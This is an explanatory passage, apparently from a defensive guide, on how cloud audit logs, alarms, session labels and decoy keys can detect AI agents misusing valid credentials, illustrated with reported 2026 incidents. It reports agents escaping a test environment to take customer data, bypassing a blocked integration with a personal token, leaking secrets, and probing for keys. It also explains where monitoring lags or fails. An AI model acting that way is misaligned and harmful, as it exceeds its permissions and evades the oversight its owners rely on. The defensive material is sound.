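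| Google Cloud | Configuration changes | Data access and requests to view settings, except in BigQuery | 400 days for configuration changes; 30 days for data access |

The retention periods for Azure and Google Cloud are those in force in 2025. Only Google Cloud's record of configuration changes lasts the 180 days that CERT-In recommends. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. After a delay that long, Entra's standard logs would no longer show how an intruder had signed in.

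Records also take time to arrive. CloudTrail publishes log files about every five minutes, according to Tutorials Dojo, a training site. Azure's activity log can take from a few minutes to about 20. Some alarms are quicker because they don't wait for the files. According to AWS, its Config service detects changes to agents' policies in near real time, and one of its ready-made rules checks for full administrator rights.

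### One log record, field by field

Suppose an intruder has used the reporting agent's old key to replace the code of the retailer's scheduled function. The new code creates a user called backup-helper and makes it an administrator. CloudTrail's record of the last step would contain these fields, among others:

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 02:14:09 | When AWS received the request |
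| Principal | The role staff-setup | Whose permissions AWS checked |
| Session | scheduled-function | Which use of the role made the request |
| Action | AttachUserPolicy | The caller attached a policy to a user |
| Resource | User backup-helper; policy AdministratorAccess | Who gained which permissions |
| Source address | An address belonging to AWS | The function ran on AWS's own machines |
| Result | No error code | AWS allowed the request |

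Nothing here identifies the intruder or the reporting agent, because the role belongs to the function and the address is one the function might use on any night. To find the cause, an investigator has to look for earlier changes to the function. A record from 02:11 would show that a request from an outside address had used the reporting agent's service account to replace the function's code. That record would also contain the key's identifier, which the investigator could use to find other logged requests made with the key.

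The session field would be more useful if the retailer's launcher put a task number in the session name each night, because a reviewer could then match each request to a task. An intruder who took on the role by another route could choose any name, so a familiar session name doesn't prove that the launcher started the session.

### Administrator actions that deserve an alarm

Eight kinds of administrator action are worth an alarm because they extend an intruder's access, hide it or make the damage hard to undo.

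| Action | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Adding a key or login method | Access continues after the owner revokes the first credential |
| Granting a role or widening a policy | A principal gains permissions that nobody planned for it |
| Changing a trust relationship | Outsiders can enter without stealing another credential |
| Reducing or stopping logging | The owner loses evidence of what follows |
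| Turning off a security setting | A barrier disappears for everyone |
| Making a resource public | Anyone can read it without a credential |
| Starting large computing capacity | The owner pays, and the intruder gets machines inside the account |
| Deleting backups | The owner can't recover from later destruction |

An authenticator app that an attacker adds to an account keeps working after the victim changes the password, until somebody finds and removes it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker used stolen sign-in sessions. In 19 of the organisations, the attacker removed the victim's second login factor and registered a new one within three hours. The report doesn't mention AI agents.

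For a program, the equivalent is a new secret on its service account or application. In October 2026, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used stolen credentials for applications belonging to ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software, to enter its customers' Entra tenants. The group used ARTEX, a set of AI agents built for testing networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026), the group keeps its access by adding credentials to existing applications. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the new secrets in one tenant were valid until 2028. An application there also added itself to the top administrator role. Microsoft Defender has a specific alert for that action.

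In another Azure intrusion, an alarm on the first role grant would have come about an hour before the attacker reached the company's Azure resources. In Sysdig's timeline, a service principal made itself administrator of the whole Entra directory about two and a half minutes after its first login, using a permission it already held to grant such roles. The attacker spent the next 21 minutes adding secrets to 26 applications. More than 40 minutes later, the attacker used elevateAccess, a request that lets a directory administrator assign roles over the company's Azure resources, and took an owner-level role seven seconds afterwards.

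Changes to trust can be even more powerful because a single one can affect many users. According to Microsoft (2025), a group it calls Storm-0501 added federated domains, which are outside login systems that Entra relies on to confirm who someone is. The group could then sign in as nearly any user. In the example account, the nearest equivalent would be changing the list of principals that may take on the scheduled function's role.

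Alarms on security settings should go off when a setting changes, because a later inspection may find nothing wrong. @IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026) describes how the group Storm-2949 opened a database firewall, copied data, and deleted the rule it had added. A weekly comparison of settings would have shown no difference. The attackers also turned off antivirus protection inside virtual machines. Azure's activity log records that someone sent a command to a machine, but not what the command did.

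Refused requests also deserve an alarm. Microsoft (2026) reports that Storm-2949 tried to add credentials to a service principal, failed because it lacked permission, and kept looking for other applications to use. An alarm that ignored failures would have missed the attempt.

Storm-0501 deleted snapshots, restore points and backup containers, and tried to remove the locks and retention rules that protected others (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Panther, a company that sells detection software, recommends an alarm on the removal of a lock because a lock overrides the user's permissions, so an attacker has to remove it before deleting what it protects. The alarm can therefore warn the owner before a backup is deleted. Panther also watches for changes that shorten the recovery period, such as turning off Azure's 14-day retention of deleted backup data.

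Administrators do all eight of these things legitimately, and many companies start new machines every day. A useful alarm on computing capacity therefore needs a narrower condition, such as an unusually expensive machine or a Region the company has never used. For the other actions, the owner can list which principals it expects to perform them.

### Google's alarm for agents that grant roles

Google Cloud's *Persistence* documents an alarm called "Persistence: Sensitive Role Granted by AI Agent". Google Cloud raises it when an agent gives somebody a role that Google considers sensitive, and rates it medium or high severity depending on the role. In Google's example, an agent gives a user the role for administering stored secrets.

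The finding relies on the record of configuration changes, so it works without data access logging. The detector looks for SetIamPolicy requests, which replace the allow policy on a resource, and checks which roles each request added. The finding shows the agent's identity, the address it called from, the role added, and the person who received it.

Google recognises the agent by its principal, the identity it acts under, rather than by its behaviour. In the example, the principal's name places it in a part of the platform reserved for agents and ends with the number of a "reasoning engine", Google's term for an agent that a customer runs on Google's AI platform. The finding can also show a service account that belongs to an agent.

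The detector therefore can't recognise an agent that works under some other identity, such as a coding assistant with a developer's login or a stray agent with a key from a public repository. It also misses an intruder's agent unless that agent takes over the identity of a registered one, in which case the finding would point to the customer's own agent.

A finding also doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a company may have built an agent to manage access. Google tells the customer to contact the project's owner first. If an intruder has compromised the agent's service account, Google suggests deleting it, but warns that every resource using that account will lose access.

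An alarm on every grant of a sensitive role, whoever makes it, would cover the agents that Google's narrower finding misses, but it would also go off whenever an administrator grants one as part of routine work. Google's finding is still useful for an organisation's own agents, because few of them should ever grant a role.

### What Azure's records showed in the Storm-3168 attack

In early June 2026, an attacker used two compromised service principals to explore a company's Azure environment, collect credentials and delete much of what was there. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes the attack for Microsoft. The title is Microsoft's name for the attacker, which Sysdig had earlier called JADEPUFFER.

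Most of the numbers below come from The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) and Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*.

| Phase | What Microsoft found | Standard log that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance, about 15.5 hours | More than 300 successful requests by one service principal to list resources; the other listed the machines and resource groups of two subscriptions in five seconds | Entra covers the sign-ins; the activity log omits ordinary requests to view settings |
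| Credential access | Retrieval of keys to several storage accounts | Activity log |
| Deletion, about seven minutes at its height | More than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of them successful | Activity log |

Microsoft probably used other telemetry to reconstruct the reconnaissance, so a customer with only the standard logs shouldn't expect to see all 300 requests. The clearest early sign was a failed request. According to Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure*, the second service principal requested the keys to a storage account that didn't exist. The mass deletions began immediately afterwards, so an alarm on that failure would have come too late to prevent much. At the peak the attacker attempted about 14 deletions a minute. At that rate, if the log lagged by five minutes, the attacker would have made about 70 more attempts before the owner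 saw the first.

Anyone with a stolen storage key can read files directly. Only the storage log records those reads, and only if the customer has turned it on. Its entries show that the caller used an account key but don't identify the service principal that obtained the key.

Permissions determined much of the damage. According to Biometric Update, the service principal had roles that let it manage storage accounts, databases and most other resources. Resource locks and deletion protection still blocked some requests. Azure's broad Contributor role lets its holder delete a storage account but not remove a lock, which is probably why the locks stayed in place.

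Microsoft's title calls the attack "agentic-driven", but the evidence from Azure is weaker than that label suggests. Azure had issued five tokens to the second service principal. Four were used for deletions, and the fifth was used for the storage inventory and the keys. Biometric Update says Microsoft took the overlapping tokens, the timing and the division of work as signs of automation, but an ordinary script can also run several tasks at once.

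The evidence for an AI agent comes largely from a previous attack by the same attacker, in which Sysdig found commands that contained natural-language reasoning and retries that adapted to errors. The Azure requests contain two mistakes that either an agent or a fixed script could have made. They named a storage account that didn't exist, which a language model might have invented or a script might have taken from an outdated list. Every attempt to delete a database also failed because the request used an unsupported version of Azure's interface. An agent that adapted to errors might have corrected the version, so this fits a fixed script slightly better.

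It is also unclear how the attacker got in. An employee of the victim had posted one service principal's secret in a public GitHub issue and later edited the post, but the secret remained in the edit history. Microsoft couldn't confirm that the attacker had used the secret.

### Keeping the log out of reach

An intruder who becomes an administrator can often stop the logging. According to AWS, stopping or deleting a trail ends the delivery of new records to the customer's bucket and to the monitoring service, but the 90-day Event history continues. Evidence of recent administrator actions therefore remains, but an alarm that depends on the trail stops working.

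The retailer can reduce this risk by keeping the log in a separate account. A company with several AWS accounts can create a single trail for all of them from its management account, as Tutorials Dojo explains, and send the records to a bucket in an account used only for logs. The reporting agent or an administrator of the retailer's main account could then delete the files only if the log account's policies allowed it.

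The retailer should also use its organisation ceiling to deny every request to stop, delete or change a trail. The denial would apply to all administrators, including an intruder who had gained administrator access. It wouldn't apply in the management account, so no agent should run there.

Integrity checks reveal changes to stored log files. CloudTrail can fingerprint each log file and list the fingerprints in a signed hourly summary. Each summary also contains the fingerprint of the previous one, so an investigator can detect an altered or missing file. These checks don't prevent deletion, and they are useful only if somebody runs them.

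Reading the log can also help an intruder, because it shows what the owner can see. AWS explains how to remove a user's permission to search the Event history, and the reporting agent doesn't need that permission.

A separate Azure subscription in the same tenant gives less protection than a separate AWS account, because the elevateAccess request lets a directory administrator assign roles in every subscription in the tenant. In the Azure intrusion that Sysdig describes, the attacker made that request and, a minute later, took the master keys to the two streams that carried the tenant's audit records. Anyone with such a key can read the stream and add false entries to it. To keep a copy of the records where an attacker couldn't reach it, the company would need to send it to a separate tenant or another provider.

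On Google Cloud, an administrator can turn off data access logging. That change alone should trigger an alarm, since it may be the last sign before somebody starts copying files.

### One rule for the example account

The retailer could begin with a rule that looks for administrator actions by unexpected principals:

- IF the action is on the watch list
- AND the principal is not expected to perform that action
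- THEN raise an alarm, whether AWS allowed the request or refused it.

The watch list contains replacing a function's code, creating a user or key, attaching or changing a policy, changing who may take on a role, and stopping or changing a trail. The retailer expects its deployment role to replace code and the scheduled function, which sets up accounts for new staff, to create users.

Suppose the agent's old key still works, and an intruder uses it at 02:11 to replace the function's code. AWS records this by default. The rule raises an alarm because the action is on the watch list and the principal is the reporting agent. It raises no alarm when the altered function creates the user backup-helper, since creating users is part of the function's job. But when the function makes the new user an administrator at 02:14, the rule raises a second alarm, because the retailer doesn't expect the function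 to attach policies. If the retailer had exempted the function from the whole watch list, it would have received only the first alarm.

Suppose the intruder uses the same key to copy every customer record and changes nothing. Fetching a file isn't on the watch list, so it doesn't trigger an alarm. AWS also doesn't record file fetches by default, so there is no log of them to check.

The retailer can turn on data events and add fetching to the list, but the reporting agent fetches files every night. If the retailer marks all the agent's fetching as expected, the rule will miss the thief again. Marking only fetches from the orders folder as expected works better. The rule then flags a thief who opens the customer records, as well as the agent on the night when it finds the orders folder empty and searches the rest of the bucket. A thief who copies only the orders folder still matches the agent's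 normal work in principal, action and resource. To detect that theft, the retailer would have to compare other details of the requests, such as their source address, their timing and the number of files.

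## Can a defender recognise an agent that uses a valid credential?

A defender can sometimes recognise the misuse of a valid credential, usually from a pattern of requests rather than a single one. In attacks that the security company Arctic Wolf described in 2026, intruders used stolen AWS credentials and AntiFox, an AI tool for testing networks, to list victims' accounts, permissions, databases and storage. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* quotes Amazon's reply that its services "were not compromised and operated as designed". The credentials were valid, so AWS carried out any request their permissions allowed.

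### Why the access can go unnoticed

Security teams often find an intruder because the platform refused a request, somebody changed a setting, or a logged request looked out of place. An agent with a working key may cause no refusals and change nothing. If it only reads files, the log may not contain its requests.

This could explain why the Indian organisations in CERT-In's advisory failed to notice the stray agents that read their records. But the advisory doesn't say which logs they kept. Some may not have logged the reads, and others may have logged them but never examined the logs. Turning on data access logging would help only the first group.

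Defenders can sometimes detect an agent that uses a valid credential, as Hugging Face did when agents used stolen ones. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis, whom Aryan quotes, therefore overstated the problem when he said that agents' access to business systems makes such an intrusion "invisible to any security measures". Ganesh Iyer of Trellix, another security company, suggests that buyers ask for concrete evidence that a product can identify misuse of a valid credential. This is sensible because a product designed to catch malware and failed logins may miss a caller whose login works.

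### Six signals and their weaknesses

If the right logs exist, a defender can compare each request with what the same principal normally does.

| Signal | Why it is suspicious | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| New network or Region | A thief usually runs a copied key on another machine | The intruder works inside the owner's network, or the owner has moved a system |
| First-time action | The reporting agent has never listed users before | A new task needs new actions, and a thief may repeat only the usual ones |
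| Burst of listing requests | A newcomer has to find out what the account contains | Inventory tools do the same, and a patient intruder spreads the requests out |
| Refusals followed by adjusted retries | The caller is looking for a way round a limit | Developers do this when fixing a program, and a broad key gets few refusals |
| Odd hours | The person who owns the key is probably asleep | Many programs run at night, including the reporting agent |
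| Requests to accounts that don't exist | Language models sometimes invent account numbers | People copy placeholder numbers from sample code, and many agents never make the mistake |

Several weak signals together can be convincing. A new address alone might only mean that a developer is working from home, but it would be much harder to explain if the same key were also used for 60 listing requests and a first attempt to create a user, all within ten minutes.

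None of the six proves that the caller is an AI agent. For example, Storm-2949 kept looking for other applications after a refusal, and Microsoft doesn't describe that attacker as an agent. The account's owner has to revoke a stolen key whoever is using it, so whether the caller is an agent hardly matters at first. It may matter later, because an agent's developer may have a transcript of what the agent did.

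Many attacking agents are still easy to notice. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google thinks that current tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in traffic and code. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* summarises a case that Cloudflare, a network services company, investigated. Attackers obtained a token linked to a compromised software build system, and investigators saw about 400 requests to export databases in one hour. The token had no limits on addresses or the number of requests. Cloudflare didn't confirm whether any data was exported.

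Few legitimate programs need 400 database exports an hour, so an alarm on the number of exports would probably have caught this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google has written rules based on behaviour and volume to detect ARTEX, the agent tool that Storm-0940 used. Google also expects attackers to become stealthier. An agent that makes one request every ten minutes would avoid most alarms for bursts of activity and could continue for weeks.

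### Requests from a legitimate address

An intruder can get past a check on addresses by working from inside a victim's network. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's incident response business, Mandiant, investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up a team of AI agents there. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) says the attacker planned, built and ran the operation in under six hours and compromised thousands of third-party credentials. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed technical problems and switched between internet addresses without help.

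Because the agents ran in the victim's cloud, their traffic to the third parties came from a legitimate organisation's addresses, which a list of known attackers probably wouldn't include. Switching addresses would also have weakened any alarm that counts requests from a single address.

The owner of the compromised cloud has a similar problem with its own resources, because an agent on a machine inside its network meets any network condition in its policies. The owner would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar program on the machine or connections to unusual destinations, but the AWS audit log doesn't record either.

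### A trusted application's credentials

In October 2026 Storm-0940 tried two ways into Microsoft's cloud. The more conspicuous was password guessing. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations from 10 to 14 October. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones.

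Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the other method, which was to use the stolen credentials of ConnectWise's applications, which customers already trusted. Applications sign in without a person, so no one could be asked for a second login factor. An alarm on failed logins would have gone off during the password guessing but not during a successful sign-in with one of these credentials.

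According to Tom's Hardware, the agents made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes with four application credentials. Somebody who can see many tenants at once would easily notice that burst, but a single customer may have seen only one or two sign-ins by an application it trusted. Huntress, a security company that could compare tenants, had by 17 October found sign-in activity from the attacking address in almost 1,000 of them, with more than 300 successes.

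The sign-ins moved through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which Tom's Hardware says indicated "a script working from a target list". Microsoft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, attributes the sign-ins to AI agents. Both can be right, because an agent can write and run a script.

CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that most of the group's targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting privileged access at many organisations. To keep that access, it had to add credentials or change roles. These are administrator actions, so a customer who missed the sign-in had another chance to notice the attack.

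### Counting the false alarms

Hostile requests are so rare that even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time. If an account has n events in a day and h of them are hostile, then:

share of alarms that are true = dh ÷ (dh + f(n − h))

Here d is the share of hostile events that set off the alarm, and f is the share of harmless events that do. Suppose d is 90% and f is 0.1%. These rates and all the numbers below are invented.

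| | All events | Administrator actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the day | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Hostile events | 20 | 2 |
| True alarms | 18 | 1.8 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 0.2 |
| Share of alarms that are true | under 2% | about 90% |

The alarm is equally accurate in both columns. The results differ because one administrator action in 100 is hostile, compared with one event in 50,000 overall. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 500,000 for nine in ten alarms on all events to be true.

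Both columns describe a day with an intruder in the account, but most days have none. If the intruder were active on five days a year, the alarm on administrator actions would produce about 9 true alarms and 73 false ones, so about one in nine would be true. Checking 82 alarms a year is manageable. The alarm on all events would produce 90 true alarms and about 365,000 false ones. At five minutes each, checking a single day's alarms would take more than 80 hours.

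It therefore makes sense to raise an alarm on each unexpected administrator action, but not on each slightly unusual read. For reads, the owner can compare each principal's daily total with its usual total. In an account with 500 principals, that makes only 500 comparisons a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce an average of one false alarm every two days. This check detects theft more slowly, and it can miss a thief who copies only a few files, because the total barely changes.

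Watching only administrator actions would take even fewer resources, but it would miss an agent that only reads, as the stray agents in India did. An owner with sensitive files also needs to watch the daily totals or set a rule about particular folders.

### Whose name is in the log?

Even a correct alarm can lead investigators to the wrong person. The name in the log depends on whose credential the agent used.

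| How the agent signs in | Name in the log | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| With a developer's token | The developer | Whether the developer or the agent acted |
| With a service account that several agents share | The shared account | Which agent acted |
| With its own service account | The agent | Which task it was doing, and for whom |
| With its own role and a session label | The agent and the task | Whether somebody else copied the credential |

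Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attack on METR, an AI research organisation. An attacker found an exposed dashboard for one of METR's agents and got the agent to reveal the key for its language model. The attacker then used the key for about three weeks, consuming credits that METR estimated were worth about $600,000. The key was for a model provider, not a cloud account, but a stolen cloud key poses the same problem because its use also appears under the customer's name. The US standards agency NIST warns that fixed keys don't prove who is presenting them.

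An organisation's own agents can cause the same confusion without theft. In November 2026 the network security company NordLayer published observations of agents at work. In one, a coding assistant loaded a file of secrets in 10 sessions over three weeks. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the assistant couldn't find its configuration file and leaked live passwords. In another, an agent used a personal token where an integration was blocked. A service that accepts such a token would normally log the token's owner, who may not have known about the request.

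These anecdotes come from a vendor and don't show how often agents behave this way, but they do reveal a gap in cloud monitoring. An assistant that reads a file of secrets on somebody's computer makes no request to the cloud platform, so the audit log records nothing until somebody uses one of the secrets.

### Separate identities and session labels

Infosecurity Magazine recommends that each agent have its own identity, a named owner, a record of who approved it, and a list of its credentials. The owner can tell an investigator whether a request was part of the agent's work.

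Separate identities also make unusual behaviour easier to see. Suppose three of the retailer's agents share a service account: one reads orders, one sends invoices and one restarts machines. All three actions are normal for that account, so a thief with its key could do any of them without standing out. If each agent has its own account, a restart from the account that reads orders is a first-time action and worth checking.

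But a thief who takes the reporting agent's key still appears in the log as the reporting agent. The named owner may leave the company or forget what the agent does. Separate identities also cover only the agents the company knows about, and an employee can give an unregistered agent a personal token.

A session label can identify an agent's task as well as the agent. For example, the retailer's launcher can put the task number in the session name. But an intruder who starts a session can choose any label. @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026) reports that the intruder in the AWS attack Sysdig investigated used "explore", "pwned" and "escalation" as well as "claude-session". Most intruders will probably choose less obvious labels.

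The launcher can make the label more useful by keeping a list of the sessions it starts. If the AWS log shows a session for task 4,182 and the list contains no such task, somebody else started the session. This check fails if a thief copies the temporary credential, because the real label comes with it. It also fails if the agent follows an instruction planted in an order, because the agent, the session and the task number are all genuine.

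### Credentials that nobody should use

A decoy credential is a key that the owner plants for an intruder to find. No legitimate program needs it, so any attempt to use it should trigger an alarm. The retailer could create a service account called orders-backup, give it no permissions, and leave its key in a private repository beside the reporting agent's settings.

In the formula above, a decoy brings f close to zero, so nearly every alarm is true. A false alarm could still occur if the retailer's own security scanner found the key and tested it, or if a curious employee tried it.

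Decoys can also catch an organisation's own agent if it strays from its task. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at AWS, says in Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) that agents given an impossible task start to try absurd things, such as breaking out of their restricted environment and looking for more keys. If the retailer's reporting agent did this and tried the decoy, the alarm would be correct even though no outsider was involved, because the decoy's owner had decided in advance that nobody should use it. The alarm does not require the platform to check what the owner intended, which no platform can do.

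An alarm from a decoy is more useful when the decoy is in a private repository, because it means that somebody can read the repository. A decoy on the open internet attracts strangers who have no other access to the account. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that in 2026 AWS's new decoy systems received an attack aimed at AI software after a median of 107 minutes.

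A decoy key won't expose an intruder who never finds it, who recognises it as a decoy, or who already has a key with enough access. The logs also have to cover the action the intruder tries with the decoy. On AWS, an attempt to list users appears in the standard log even if AWS refuses it, but an attempt to fetch a file may not appear unless the retailer has turned on logging of data events.

### What happened when agents met decoys

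Amazon runs a network of decoy systems called MadPot, and AWS presented a study of its results on 3 December 2026. One decoy imitated a server that offers tools to agents, and one of its tools supplied fake cloud credentials. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) says the tools had no public documentation. According to Computertrends, a visitor used the right tool to take the credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions, and tested them within ten seconds. It then set up scheduled tasks to keep its access, listed storage buckets and users, and tried five ways of sending out the fake data.

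AWS is moderately confident that the visitor was an autonomous agent. It argues that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have made a typing error, while a fixed script couldn't have used tools it had never seen. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed its strategy. A person stepping in to redirect the agent might also have caused those pauses.

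The visitor made 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about seven a minute. Many ordinary programs act much faster, so an alarm based only on speed could easily have missed it. The attempt to use the fake credentials was a far clearer sign.

This evidence comes from one agent on one decoy server, which AWS had designed to attract attackers. It doesn't show how often an agent inside a working account would find and try a planted key. The study also can't measure how many agents recognised a decoy and left without touching it.

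Amazon's decoys also caught agents in a campaign that began in October 2026. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes agents that stole keys for language models and used them to pay for more attacks. Some agents sent requests to decoys that imitated services for accessing these models. The requests contained the agents' working records, so Amazon could see their instructions and targets. Amazon couldn't verify every result in the records, and some of the listed targets may not have been breached.

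In one of these operations, the attackers told the agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. This makes a decoy key more likely to succeed, because an agent has to test a key to grade it. But an agent that finds a key with no permissions may drop it after a single request, so the owner may get only one record and can't wait for another before investigating.

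## Is there time to act on an alarm?

An owner can investigate the first alarm and still be too late. A response prevents a harm only if it meets this condition:

log delay + detection + decision + revocation < time to harm

Log delay is the time the platform takes to deliver a record. Detection ends when a rule or a person flags the record, and decision ends when a person or program chooses to act. Revocation ends when the platform starts rejecting the intruder's requests. Time to harm starts with the first request that could set off an alarm.

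### The condition in the example account

The intruder in the earlier example replaced the scheduled function's code at 02:11 and had administrator access by 02:14. Suppose the intruder also began copying 50,000 order files at 02:11, at 20 a second. The table allows five minutes for CloudTrail to deliver the record, and the other times in it are invented.

| Step | A person decides | A program decides |
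|---|---|---|
| Log delay | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Detection | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Decision | 20 minutes | None |
| Revocation | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Order files copied by then | 37,200 | 8,400 |

Copying every file would take about 42 minutes, so both responses stop the theft before it finishes. The program stops it with 41,600 files still uncopied, and the person stops it with 12,800 uncopied.

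Neither response stops the intruder from becoming an administrator, because that takes three minutes and the log entry takes five to appear. In the AWS intrusion that Sysdig investigated, the intruder took about as long to create a new administrator after first changing the function. A faster detector would help a little. AWS Config detects policy changes in near real time, so a program could remove the new administrator's rights within a minute or two, but the intruder could use that time to create more keys.

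Azure's activity log can lag by 20 minutes. With the other times unchanged, the automatic response would take 22 minutes, and 26,400 files would be lost by then. The human response would take 46 minutes, which is too late to save any files.

Reading the database password takes a single request. An alarm can't prevent it, because the platform has already returned the password by the time the record of the request arrives.

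### Five minutes from a code search to stolen secrets

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub for application secrets and used them to enter organisations' Entra tenants. In one case, an agent found a leaked secret in public code and signed in as a service principal. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, the agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault five minutes after the search started.

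The victim had less than five minutes to respond. The attacker spent part of that time searching GitHub, which leaves no record in the victim's tenant, so the sign-in was the first event the victim could have noticed.

The agent's first batch of requests to Key Vault failed because they used the wrong version of Azure's interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent switched to the correct version, which the Storm-3168 attacker never did, and retrieved the secrets. Failed requests to a store of secrets would be a good trigger for an alarm, but a person can't act on one in 28 seconds, and most logs wouldn't have delivered the record by then.

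The agent in the five-minute case probably used ARTEX, the set of agents that Storm-0940 used against ConnectWise's customers, but press accounts differ. Help Net Security places the case in a campaign built on ARTEX. Cybersecurity360 says that Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general and didn't name ARTEX. It was discussing a later Microsoft report, dated 25 November, which may explain the difference. The summary of Microsoft's post names ARTEX as the tool for the GitHub searches but doesn't mention the five-minute case.

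According to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026), five minutes is the time in one observed case, not the average of the incidents Microsoft analysed. Other intruders may be slower, but a company can't count on having more time.

### Attacks that took hours or days

Other attacks left more time. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, and IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* reports that in the fastest cases, intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. This figure probably isn't independent of Microsoft's findings, since Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* attributes it to Microsoft's data, and Infosecurity Magazine had already reported in October that Storm-0940 "often" gained privileged access that quickly. The reports differ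 on whether access within three hours is typical or exceptional.

*Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026) describes an attack on the security company Barracuda, where Kjoelen is head of security. Barracuda had given a vendor a cloud key for a project and never retired the key. The attacker apparently found it in the vendor's compromised development systems and first used it at 04:33 on 1 November. Within minutes the attacker began mapping what the key could reach, and then used it to read stored secrets, including other AWS keys and secrets for Azure service principals.

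Over the next day, the attacker used those secrets to get from Barracuda's cloud accounts into a data analytics system, then obtained a token for Barracuda's source code, and then got into Kubernetes clusters. They also made Barracuda's build system print its own secrets into a log, encoded so that the automatic masking wouldn't hide them. In all, the attacker reached about ten cloud accounts.

The last recorded activity came at 23:31 on 2 November, about 43 hours after the first, although Kjoelen puts the span at roughly 44. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Hacken zonder vakkennis*, an employee first saw something odd on 4 November, when the attack was already over, so neither figure measures how long Barracuda took to detect it.

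Kjoelen says the attacker's methods matched ARTEX. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the FBI considers ARTEX noisy enough to set off alarms but often too fast for human defenders. At Barracuda, the late alarm seems to have been a bigger problem than the attacker's speed. The first secrets probably couldn't have been saved, but a response within 31 minutes would have come before most of the next day's spread.

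The same is probably true of a 72-hour attack that the security company Sygnia investigated. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a lone attacker got an AWS key through a weak internet-facing application. The attacker then used AI to search for secrets, create new keys and users, and copy databases at the same time. To put pressure on the victim, the attacker also blocked access to storage, emptied message queues and cut the number of running containers to zero. Sygnia found that gaps in the victim's monitoring had helped the attacker. It also estimates that the attack would have taken weeks without AI, but nobody tested this, and Sygnia sells incident response.

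Slow detection can also give stray agents more time to act. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes how the ARTEX agent escaped its test environment while a researcher was using it to run a security benchmark. The agent took customer data from an internal sales application at WorkOS, which makes a platform for software developers. WorkOS acknowledged that it had been slow to detect the agent's requests.

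| Case | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, one case | From a search of public code to data leaving Key Vault | 5 minutes |
| Google, one case reported by Help Net Security | From a compromised account to deep system access | 15 minutes |
| FBI, fastest cases | From first targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| Barracuda | From the first to the last recorded activity | About 43 hours |
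| Sygnia | The attack as a whole | 72 hours |

These times have different start and end points, so they can't be averaged or read as a trend. The two longest also include everything the attacker did after the first theft. The attacker in Barracuda's case began reading secrets early, so the first harm may have come almost as quickly as in Microsoft's case.

David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, says in IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* that AI agents stole data from one of his customers and encrypted its file system in 14 minutes, and that the company noticed about four and a half hours later. Nobody has independently verified this, and Kennedy doesn't say whether a cloud account was involved.

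### Revoking a leaked key before anyone uses it

The owner has much more time if the response starts when a key leaks instead of when somebody uses it. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026, although their owners had had at least three years to revoke them.

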